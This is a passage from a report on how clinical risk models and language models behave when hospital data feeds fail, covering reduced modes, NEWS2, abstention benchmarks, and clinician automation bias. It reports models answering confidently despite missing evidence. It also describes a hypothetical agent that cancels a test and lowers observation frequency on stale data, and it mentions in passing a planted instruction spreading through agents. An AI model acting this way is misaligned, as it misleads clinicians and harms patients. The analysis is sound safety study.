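Hospitals should, however, compare models by how well they perform with inputs missing, not by how little performance they lose. On the intensive-care dataset with scans and text, a mixture-of-experts model called FuseMoE fell from 0.811 to 0.736 when each input had a 50% chance of removal. ShaSpec, which separates information that the inputs share from information specific to each, fell only from 0.656 to 0.615. FuseMoE lost more but still performed far better with inputs missing than ShaSpec did with all of them.

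### Gates for unreliable sources

Routing treats a source as present or absent. A gate can also reduce the weight of a source that is present but old or patchy. Ahmed (2026), in *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting*, built a gate that considers how much of each source is present, how old it is and how much it varies. The network turns these into a number g for each source, and the source's weight is

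weight = e^g / (the sum of e^g over all available sources)

If vital signs and laboratory results both have g = 1, each has a weight of 50%. If the laboratory results age and their g falls to −1, their weight drops to 12%. If the laboratory results are missing, the gate sets their weight to zero.

This is a sensible idea, but it brought no clear benefit in Ahmed's test. The gated model's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.224, compared with 0.240 for a standard network without the gate, and removing parts of the gate made little difference. The data were also partly simulated, so the result is weak evidence for or against using the gate with real patients. This kind of gate would not protect against tampering, because it could give full weight to a false lactate value with a fresh timestamp.

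### Models that need only vital signs

Sepsis models with few inputs have existed for at least a decade. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* (Desautels, Calvert and colleagues, 2016) described InSight, a model from the company Dascena that used age and seven bedside measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and a consciousness score. At the onset of sepsis, its AUROC was 0.880, compared with 0.803 for the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an older bedside score. Four hours before onset, InSight's AUROC was only 0.74.

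The result at onset probably overstates the model's performance, because the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on blood pressure and consciousness, which were also inputs. When Desautels and colleagues then deleted about 60% of the measurements at random, InSight's AUROC fell to 0.781, below that of MEWS with complete data. They kept each patient's first reading of every kind, but an attack might remove those readings too.

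The later Keimyung study is more encouraging for general wards. The commercial score clearly outperformed the National Early Warning Score, which has similar inputs, even when it used only age and five vital signs. However, the result comes from one hospital and partly from the company that makes the model.

If the vital-signs feed fails as well, nurses could type a few values into a laptop that runs the model without a network, along with a lactate result phoned through from the laboratory. With these values, the toy model would give the correct risk of 55% for the invented patient. But at two minutes per patient, a round of a 20-bed ward would take 40 minutes, so the model could not update every 15 minutes. Even one round every four hours, or six a day, would take four hours of staff time daily. Nurses would also make typing errors, and range checks catch only the crude ones.

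### Paper early-warning scores

Nurses can also calculate NEWS2, the current version of the National Early Warning Score, on paper. It gives points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and for needing extra oxygen. The total runs from 0 to 20. According to *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, 7 or more requires urgent review by a senior clinician.

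Suppose the invented patient has these readings at 08:00.

| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 115 a minute | 2 |
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation, without extra oxygen | 95% | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Total | | 7 |

The patient gets an urgent review even though nobody on the ward has seen the lactate of 4.0. If the pulse were the only abnormal reading, the paper score would total 2 and would not show the danger.

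Paper scores have been hard to beat in large comparisons. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* cites a 2023 evaluation in which NEWS2 matched or outperformed 36 other early-warning scores in 120 of 123 patient groups. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well six scores predicted death on a ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, using 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. The table gives the positive predictive value of three of these scores at thresholds of similar sensitivity.

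| Score | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| eCART, a machine-learning model | 0.895 | 17.3% |
| NEWS, the earlier version of NEWS2 | 0.829 | 9.5% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, an AI model | 0.808 | 6.3% |

NEWS was more accurate than the Epic model, even though the Epic model had data from a working electronic record. eCART was clearly better than both, so AI can improve on NEWS. The research team's affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART, so an independent comparison is desirable.

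These models did not have the same inputs as NEWS. To evaluate a reduced mode, the hospital should give the reduced model and the paper score the same vital signs, from the same patients and hours, and set both to flag the same number of patients. Unless the model catches clearly more of the patients who deteriorate, the paper score is the safer choice. It works without a network, a colleague can check the addition, and staff can keep using it if the outage gets worse.

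The paper score has weaknesses too. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 produces many false positives, and in the Yale study nearly a third of patients reached a NEWS of 5 at some point. A computer calculated the scores in that study. Nurses working by hand during a crisis will make mistakes and may miss some rounds, so paper scoring would probably perform somewhat worse than the Yale figures.

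### A ladder for the ward

The hospital can arrange these options as a ladder, with a fixed rule for each move between them. The table shows an example ladder for the invented patient's ward. Its times and limits are illustrative, and a hospital would need to set its own.

| State of the data | What the model shows | What staff do | Step down if | Step up if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All feeds sound | Full score every 15 minutes | Usual care, including NEWS2 | The laboratory feed exceeds its time limit or ordered results are overdue | Already at the top |
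| Laboratory feed lost | "Vital signs only", with alerts but no low scores | Telephone the laboratory for urgent results and calculate NEWS2 at least every four hours | Vital signs stop, the record becomes read-only, somebody suspects tampering, or 24 hours pass without renewed approval | The feed has worked for two hours, sampled results match the analysers, and a named clinician approves |
| Record read-only | "Off since 10:00", with no score | Chart and calculate NEWS2 on paper, and use old results only with their dates | Staff cannot open the record | New vital signs reach both the record and the model, and a named clinician approves |
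| Everything lost | Nothing | Use paper charts and NEWS2, and send results by telephone or runner | Already at the bottom | Technicians have cleared the record and staff can read it |

The system should switch to a more reduced mode automatically where possible, because a delay leaves staff with unsound scores. Returning to a fuller mode should be slower and need a person's approval. Otherwise, the Swedish record that worked on and off for 12 hours would have switched a ward between modes repeatedly, and staff would not have known which version of the score they were looking at.

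In the read-only state, staff can still open the record, but no new measurements are coming in. A model that reads the record every 15 minutes would keep calculating scores from frozen data. The hospital should therefore switch the model off at this step, even though the software could continue.

For the invented patient, the feed stops at 02:00 and the timeout alarm sounds at about 02:46. The model switches to its vital-signs version, and the screen shows staff that laboratory results are missing. At 08:00 the fast heart rate brings the model's risk estimate to 22%, which triggers an alert, and NEWS2 reaches 7. Either the alert or the NEWS2 score should prompt a doctor to telephone the laboratory and learn that the lactate is 4.0. If technicians make the record read-only at 10:00, the ward loses the model but already has the patient's paper score.

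The toy model has only one input left at this stage, so its alert amounts to the rule "heart rate above 110", which a nurse could apply without a computer. Real models with several vital signs can do more than apply a rule like this, but the hospital should check that they do.

### Is some prediction better than none?

The argument that a model should always be kept running because staff can use extra information justifies a reduced mode only if the predictions still contain information. The results from Keimyung and from Siddappa and colleagues suggest that models without laboratory results can usually rank patients usefully, although a useful ranking doesn't help if no patient reaches the alert threshold. But the Kinyarwanda model without its tokenizer produced probabilities that contained no information about the message.

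The argument also overlooks that staff without the model can still examine the patient and calculate a paper score such as NEWS2. A reduced model with an AUROC of 0.75 is better than chance, but that doesn't justify using it if NEWS2 reaches 0.80 on the same patients.

A poor prediction can do harm even if staff are free to ignore it. A false low score can delay a review, and false alarms take nurses away from other patients. Bayizere removed a simple keyword-based fallback from the triage prototype because it sent most critical cases to the routine queue. The prototype now gives no answer when its main model is unavailable, which is safer than a wrong answer that looks routine. For the same reason, the ward's vital-signs mode hides low scores but keeps alerts.

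Finally, the fallback has to be working when the hospital needs it. Tests of missing data assume the software is still running and usually simulate smaller faults than an attack would cause. Zhang and colleagues simulated problems such as loose electrodes and patient movement. Hooman and colleagues never removed the structured measurements because they considered these consistently available in intensive care, but ransomware can make them unavailable along with everything else.

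A reduced model on the same server as the full one will usually fail when the full one does. If nine out of ten attacks that stopped the laboratory feed also stopped the server, the reduced model would run in only one of the ten, however well it performed in tests. A copy on a laptop that staff normally keep off the network would stay usable in more attacks, as long as the laptop has a charged battery, a login that works offline and a recent version of the model.

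Even a paper score can depend on the network. If the only NEWS2 chart is a file on a shared drive, nurses cannot print it once the drive is locked. Each ward needs a stock of printed charts, along with thermometers and blood-pressure cuffs that work without a connection.

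## Language models working from incomplete records

A sepsis score has a fixed list of inputs, so software can count how many are blank. A language model instead reads whatever text the hospital's software sends. If the request for laboratory results fails, the model may receive a shorter record and write a fluent summary with no sign that the results are missing.

### Not done, not recorded or not retrievable

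An entry can be missing for several reasons. Perhaps nobody did the test or gave the drug. Perhaps somebody did but has not recorded it. Or the entry exists in a system that the software cannot reach. This is what a language model might find in the invented patient's record at 08:30, more than six hours after the laboratory feed stopped:

| In the record | What happened | Sound advice | Advice if the model gets the reason wrong |
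|---|---|---|---|
| No blood cultures | Not done: nobody took any | Take cultures now | "Await culture results" |
| No paracetamol | Not recorded: a nurse gave 1 g at 07:30 | Ask the nurse before giving more | "Give 1 g for fever" |
| No lactate since 01:00, when it was 1.2 | Not retrievable: the laboratory measured 4.0 at 08:00 | Telephone the laboratory | "Lactate normal, no repeat requested" |

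A summary such as "Fever overnight, lactate normal, no paracetamol given" could match an incomplete record on every point and still mislead the doctor who reads it. Wrong advice can delay a test, double a dose or hide a dangerous result.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give an exact condition for treating a missing entry as a "no". The evidence must be complete, and it must cover everything the question asks about. If S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence, the second condition is

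S(q) ⊆ S(E)

Even a complete list of the allergies recorded up to last Tuesday's backup can't show that a patient has no allergies today, because someone may have discovered one since.

The team tested three families of language models on 2,500 pairs of examples. The examples in each pair had the same question and facts, and differed only in how complete the evidence was. The models often recognised complete evidence even when the text did not call it complete, but also tended to treat partial evidence as complete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with another. *ClosureBench* (2026) found the opposite error in some models, which answered "unknown" when the record was complete enough to justify a "no". A hospital can't fix the problem by telling a model to doubt every blank, because on an ordinary day most blanks mean that nobody ordered the test.

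Explicitly labelling missing data may not help a language model much. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, asked language models to estimate the risk of death for 500 coronary-care patients from their laboratory tests. They measured error with log-loss, which penalises confident wrong estimates most heavily. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the log-loss was 0.533 when the prompt left out missing tests and 0.534 when it listed them as "Not measured". It fell to 0.426 when the prompt explained that doctors often omit a test because the patient is stable.

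Like a missing-value indicator, that explanation helps on a normal day but misleads during an outage, when it would lead the model to treat every patient's missing laboratory results as reassuring. The prompt is easy to change if somebody remembers that the instruction is there, whereas a conventional risk model that has learned the same pattern has to be retrained or swapped for a different version.

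### Deciding, asking or deferring

When a record is incomplete, a language model can answer anyway, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested how three models choose between these actions. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the evidence for 50 synthetic patients with 49 different conditions, which made 200 situations. The models did not know how much evidence remained hidden. A model that asked could pick one hidden item, and then had to diagnose or defer.

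| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Deferred | Asked when all the evidence was already visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% | 2% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. If a hospital replaced one model with another, its software could therefore go from asking about most patients to diagnosing most of them. Some of the difference may come from the settings, since the researchers turned off GPT's extended reasoning and left the other two models at their defaults.

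Asking did little for accuracy. Qwen asked 105 questions that the researchers could answer. When given the item it asked for, it made 71 diagnoses, of which 46 were right. When given a random item instead, it made 60, of which 40 were right. Choosing the item therefore led to 11 more diagnoses, six right and five wrong, and the gain in right answers could easily be due to chance.

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain, and it made 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses. With all three choices, it made 27 fewer correct diagnoses overall (78) and only two fewer wrong ones (30). The third choice helped more when all the evidence was visible, reducing wrong diagnoses from nine to two in 50 cases. But in half of those cases, Qwen had asked a question that had no answer, and the case ended without reaching a clinician.

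The study didn't define the right action for each situation, so it can't show which model behaved most safely. It also used symptoms and medical history, which a nurse can often get from the patient even when every computer is down.

### Exam questions with facts removed

To build MedAbstain, a benchmark that tests whether models will decline to answer, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (*Knowing When to Abstain*, 2026) used a language model to delete key details from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions and judged abstention right for 38. Qwen models abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11.

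OpenAI's GPT-4.1 never abstained on questions from which facts had been deleted. On one set of questions, its accuracy fell from 76% to 60% after the deletions, so they had removed information it needed. It may have kept answering partly because the prompt instructed the models to make their "best effort and select the correct answer". In general, offering an option to abstain raised the models' measured uncertainty more than deleting the facts did. Hospitals should therefore give a model an explicit way to decline, although it may rarely use it.

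*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents MedQAbstain, which removes the correct answer and offers "I abstain" as a choice. Models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question.

The models tested in MedAbstain date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have shown the same tendency. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct choice from 500 exam questions, and five leading models still picked an answer in 55% to 81% of cases. The models also gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 open-ended health questions, and to 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to trick them. Prompts that stressed safety reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

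### When nobody can answer the question

MedAbstain resembles a data outage more closely than the tests that remove the correct answer do. In those tests the model has all the facts, so one that picks a wrong option has failed to reject bad choices rather than overlooked missing data. Hiding the question is like a total loss of data, and it is worrying that models still answered when this was done.

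Deleting a sentence from an exam question, like deleting random values from a risk model's inputs, is milder than losing a whole feed. But the exam is harder in one respect, because the model has to notice the gap without help. Hospital software can often detect a failed request and report it to the model. These benchmarks don't measure how much that report would help.

They also cover little of what happens after a model declines. MediQ, an earlier benchmark that Yang and Wu describe, lets a model request more information about a patient. Simply prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse, even though the information existed and somebody could supply it. During an outage, the laboratory may have the result but nobody free to answer the telephone, or the old scan may be on a locked server. If a model asked three questions about each patient on a full 20-bed ward,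 staff would have to handle 60 questions, many of them unanswerable.

A model could wait instead of asking. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a small model to follow emergency conversations and hold back its diagnosis until it had enough information. Its first diagnosis was correct in 76.7% of cases in one dataset and 51.2% in another. The training penalises a wrong diagnosis more than none, but it also penalises delay. This approach makes sense in a conversation, where the next sentence may settle the diagnosis, but if the laboratory will be down for two weeks, waiting for its results effectively means going without them.

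The software should therefore tell the model which sources are down and which questions staff can still answer. The model could then ask a nurse to check the invented patient's breathing rate, add the lactate result to a short list of urgent calls to the laboratory, and leave the decision to a doctor if neither step settles the matter.

### What a summary should carry

In *EHRSummarizer*, Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues (2026) propose that, before a language model summarises a patient's record, software label each part as present, empty when queried, unavailable at that hospital, missing because of an error, or outside the query. If the software can't reach the allergy list, the summary lists it as unavailable, so that a doctor doesn't take its absence to mean the patient has no allergies. The researchers work at companies that work on such software, and they have not tested the design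 with clinicians or real patients.

These labels separate "not retrievable" from the other reasons for a gap, but "empty when queried" still covers both the blood cultures that nobody took and the paracetamol that nobody recorded. The label can also be wrong. The faulty service in Boston that reported no heart drugs would have earned the label "empty when queried" for patients who were taking them. A source marked "present" may hold only old data, so the summary needs dates as well. For the invented patient, it could begin like this:

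| Source | Status at 08:30 | Newest entry | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Read | 08:15 | Whether the patient is getting worse |
| Laboratory results | Not reachable since 02:00 | 01:00 | Whether sepsis is likely, and drug doses that depend on kidney function |
| Nurses' notes | Read | 06:40 | Drugs and fluids given overnight |
| Allergy list | Read | Last month | Choice of antibiotic |

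Ordinary software should fill in the first three columns, because it has the times and error messages, and the model might omit some of them. The last column is harder to fill. One way is to run the model with different plausible values for the missing result, as with a risk score. If a lactate of 1.2 leads to "continue observation" and 4.0 leads to "urgent review", the advice depends on the lactate, and the summary should include both versions. This takes more computing time and won't reveal every dependence, but it doesn't rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

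The warning should also appear beside the conclusion it affects. "Sepsis not excluded: no lactate since 01:00" is harder to overlook than a note at the bottom of the page, and anyone who copies the sentence into another document copies the warning too. Routine gaps, such as tests that nobody ordered, don't need a warning. If the summary listed them all, staff would soon skip the list, including the line about the failed feed.

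### Agents that act on the record

An agent is a language model that can carry out tasks, such as placing orders or adding notes to the record, as well as write text. Machcha and colleagues suggest that their multiple-choice format extends to an agent's choice of action, but they did not test this. The case for restricting agents during an outage therefore rests on reasoning about how their errors would spread.

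Suppose an agent reviews the invented patient at 06:00, when the latest lactate in the record is still the 1.2 from 01:00. It writes "sepsis unlikely, lactate normal", cancels the repeat lactate due at 08:00, and reduces the nurse's observations from hourly to every four hours. The repeat test would have shown a lactate of 4.0, but the laboratory never runs it. The next pulse reading is now due at 10:00, so the vital-signs version of the sepsis model cannot detect the patient's fast heart rate at 08:00. Another language model reads the note while preparing the morning handover and repeats that sepsis is unlikely.

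A doctor would then see a reassuring note, no active alert and a reassuring handover, and could reasonably treat them as separate pieces of evidence, even though all three came from one stale result. Reconnecting the laboratory would not correct them, because the cancelled test would produce no result and the note would stay in the record. A tampered value or an instruction hidden in a document could spread in the same way. If the agent wrote one note per patient every hour on a 20-bed ward, it would add 120 notes in six hours, and someone would have to check them all.

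Advice gives a clinician the chance to catch an error before it affects the patient. Under the earlier rule, staff should stop relying on a value when the chance that it is false exceeds L / T, the harm of doing without it divided by the harm of relying on a false one. If clinicians catch a share c of the errors in advice, the limit for advice becomes

L / ((1 − c) × T)

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that T is 20 times L. An agent that acts without review should stop when the chance of a wrong input exceeds 5%. If clinicians catch three-quarters of the errors, an agent that only advises them can continue until the chance reaches 20%. Tired staff may catch far fewer errors during an outage, which would bring the two limits closer. But as long as clinicians catch some errors, an agent should stop acting without review before it stops giving advice.

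An agent could lose permission to write to the record as soon as a feed it uses exceeds its time limit, but still draft suggestions for staff. The hospital should enforce this by withdrawing the agent's write access, since the agent may not follow an instruction in the prompt. Each entry the agent makes should list its sources and their times, so that staff can find, for example, everything it wrote after 02:00.

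### The cost of stopping an agent

Stopping an agent also leaves its work undone, at a time when staff are least able to take on more. Suppose antibiotic orders at this hospital lapse after 48 hours unless somebody renews them, which the agent normally does. If it stops at 02:00, an order due for renewal at 06:00 may lapse, causing a patient with a known infection to miss a dose. Nurses who have relied on the agent for a year may not think to check. Missing the renewal could well do more harm than renewing the antibiotic on slightly old data.

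An agent can also lose access partway through a task, for example after cancelling a patient's current blood thinner but before ordering its replacement, which leaves the patient with neither.

These are strong reasons against cutting an agent off, though they don't justify letting it continue as before. The hospital can make the agent's list of unfinished tasks available outside the record, with a deadline and a named person for each, and update it every few minutes so that a recent copy survives a sudden failure. Paired orders should go through together or not at all. A hospital might also let the agent continue a few tasks that maintain existing treatment and don't depend on the lost feed. Renewing an antibiotic for one more day could qualify if its dose doesn't depend on blood results, but cancelling a test or lowering a dose would not.

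Even apparently harmless actions, such as ordering a new blood test, can cause problems during an outage. A laboratory that is working by hand and accepting only critical samples, as happened at Hillel Yaffe, could not cope with an agent that requested a test for every patient with an old result. The agent should instead list these requests and let a clinician choose which patients need the test most.

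## How clinicians respond when the model goes silent

Abstention, reduced modes and warning labels all leave the final decision to a clinician, so their value depends on what that person does next. Most research on abstention never observes this. Researchers combine a model's past predictions with clinicians' past decisions, using a formula such as

team accuracy = c × A(model) + (1 − c) × A(alone)

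Here c is coverage, A(model) is the model's accuracy on the cases it answers, and A(alone) is clinicians' unaided accuracy on the remaining cases. If a model answers 80% of cases and gets 95% of them right, and unaided clinicians get 62% of the rest right, the team's accuracy is 88.4%.

Clinicians may treat a missing prediction as information about the patient, but the formula assumes they decide as if the model did not exist.

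### An experiment with 259 clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine. Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians decided whether to give the matching treatments: antibiotics, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) and steroids.

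Everyone worked through the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a model's score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that the researchers withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions. Nearly all 28 were wrong. The screen showed "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld score. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not reveal whether the model had predicted that the patient had the condition.

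The table compares treatment decisions for the conditions with unreliable predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given to patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given to patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, despite contrary evidence. When an abstention message replaced the predictions, clinicians no longer gave more unnecessary treatment than they did without AI, but they still missed 11 more of every 100 treatments that patients needed (statistically significant at the 5% level). Missing an antibiotic can be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one, so the overall accuracy figure understates the problem.

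The comparison with no AI has a weakness, because clinicians always saw those three cases first. They might have missed more treatments in the later cases anyway if they became tired or hurried. The comparison between the two randomised groups avoids this problem, and both groups missed almost the same share of needed treatments. So the safer conclusion is that hiding a wrong prediction prevented overtreatment but not undertreatment.

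Missed treatments rose mostly among the 181 clinicians who reported never having used a decision-support tool, from 30% to 43%. Among the other 78, the rate rose from 35% to 37%. Experience may help people interpret an abstention, but the study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. The survey question also covered decision-support tools in general, which could include simple rule-based alerts. Length of training made little difference, as missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

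Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found nothing, even though they had just confirmed that it did not. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. A partial outage could have a similar effect if the sepsis score disappeared while scores for falls and bedsores remained.

The study used written cases in a 20-minute survey, and the researchers chose which predictions to withhold based on the true diagnoses. A hospital cannot select predictions this way, and an outage would remove correct predictions along with wrong ones.

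### Results that point the other way

An earlier experiment found that telling people a model had abstained made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The model had abstained on all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its underlying predictions were right half the time. They varied whether participants saw the prediction and whether they were told that the model had abstained.

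| | Abstention not mentioned | Abstention mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% correct | 61.9% correct |
| Prediction shown | About 57% correct | About 59% correct |

The figures in the bottom row are calculated from the averages in the paper. People did best when they knew the model had abstained but could not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. The clinicians in the respiratory-failure study also rated cases as slightly harder when the model abstained, but they still missed treatments.

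The two results may be compatible. The wildlife study reported overall accuracy, which can rise even if people miss more animals, as long as they also raise fewer false alarms. Its participants also answered only one question per photograph, so they had no other scores to attend to. The researchers doubted that the pattern would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

Abstention may also affect how people treat later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 455 online participants each made eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI showed "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions, chosen at random. The other group always received advice. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

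People who rated themselves as financially skilled followed the AI's advice in 53% of decisions if it had sometimes abstained, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Everyone else followed it in 68% of decisions with abstention and 73% without, a difference small enough to be chance. The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. A hospital might see a similar split between senior and junior staff, but the participants were not clinicians, and an AI that abstains on two of eight decisions is very different from a model that is off for a month.

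### Four things a clinician may see

At 08:00 the hypothetical patient's true risk of sepsis is 55%, but the model has no current lactate result. The hospital's software settings determine what a nurse sees.

| On the screen | What it means | How staff could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| No alert, model working | The estimated risk is below the threshold | "The patient doesn't have sepsis" |
| No alert, model off | There is no estimate | "The risk is low" |
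| "Unable to give a score" | The software judged the inputs unsound | "The model found nothing", or "Something is unusual about this patient" |
| "11.5%, using lactate from 01:00" | The estimate depends on a seven-hour-old result | "The risk is now about 11.5%" |

An absent alert looks the same whether the model is working or off, but only a working model provides any reassurance. Suppose 5% of patients on a ward are developing sepsis, and a working model flags 60% of them and 10% of the others. The risk for a patient without an alert is then

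(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 2.3%

If the model is off, each patient's risk of sepsis is still 5%. A nurse who doesn't know the model is off will think the risk is about half that.

Breast screening provides some evidence that people treat silence as reassurance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the effect was large. Nurses are in much the same position as those readers when a sepsis alert stops working without notice.

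A score marked as old can mislead in a different way, because the number is easier to use than the warning. A doctor may decide that 11.5% is a little too low and raise it to 15%, when nothing on the screen suggests 55%. Another experiment in Sánchez's review shows how strongly suggestions can influence experts. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products. Nothing warned the readers to doubt them, so a label might reduce the effect.

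### What to put in the notice

The three experiments give limited guidance on wording. All used short messages without a specific reason, and none compared these with messages that explained which data were missing. The case for giving a reason is therefore indirect. If the model abstains because a laboratory connection failed, the abstention has nothing to do with the patient, and a notice that identifies the failed connection makes it harder for clinicians to conclude that the model found nothing.

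Knowing why the model went silent also gives staff something to act on, for example by phoning the laboratory. Sánchez warns that explanations software generates after a prediction can increase trust without helping people spot errors. A reason such as the time of the last laboratory result is less open to this objection because it is a fact that staff can check.

The notice should show the age of the data, not the time of the calculation. A model that runs every 15 minutes could display "Updated 08:00" beside a score that uses a lactate result from 01:00. The timestamp would be correct, but most readers would assume the data were recent.

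A banner across the top of every screen suits a fault that affects the whole ward. But a permanent banner soon becomes part of the background, and a doctor who checks one patient on a phone may not see it. The software should therefore also put a short notice where the score normally appears. For the invented patient, it could read:

"Sepsis alert OFF since 02:00. No laboratory results. This is not a low-risk result. Calculate NEWS2 and phone the laboratory for urgent results."

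On ordinary days, the same space could show "Checked 08:00, below alert threshold". An empty space would then always mean a fault, so nurses would have a chance of noticing that an alert had silently stopped. The message adds text to a crowded screen, but it can be small, and it would make the first two rows of the table look different.

A hospital should test its notice by checking what staff do after reading it, because understanding the message is not enough. The clinicians in the respiratory-failure study had all confirmed what the abstention message meant. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists classified breast scans and chose treatment plans. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still chose the wrong plan to match a wrong AI estimate, an error that a quiz about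 the scans would have missed.

### Loss of skill after relying on AI

A clear notice is less useful if staff have lost the skill that the model replaced. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

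*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

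The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less attentive without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), says busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests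 they may have changed their habits instead.

The study's figures add to the doubt. Even with AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved without it. Either their attention slipped on all days, or patients in the later period had fewer adenomas to find. The fall was also largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, as one would expect if that rate had been unusually high by chance and then returned to normal.

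van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors shift their effort to other parts of the task when a tool reliably handles one part. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. In a reply, the Polish team described its work as hypothesis-generating.

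A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
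|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had AI. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the change from before to after includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial therefore makes a large lasting loss unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

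Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. AI may even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had learned with AI later performed better, but the study had only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result.

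The Polish and Norwegian studies also measured doctors in different situations. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the tool is gone. If so, the first days of an outage would be the most dangerous, because staff would have relied on the model until it stopped.

### How an outage differs

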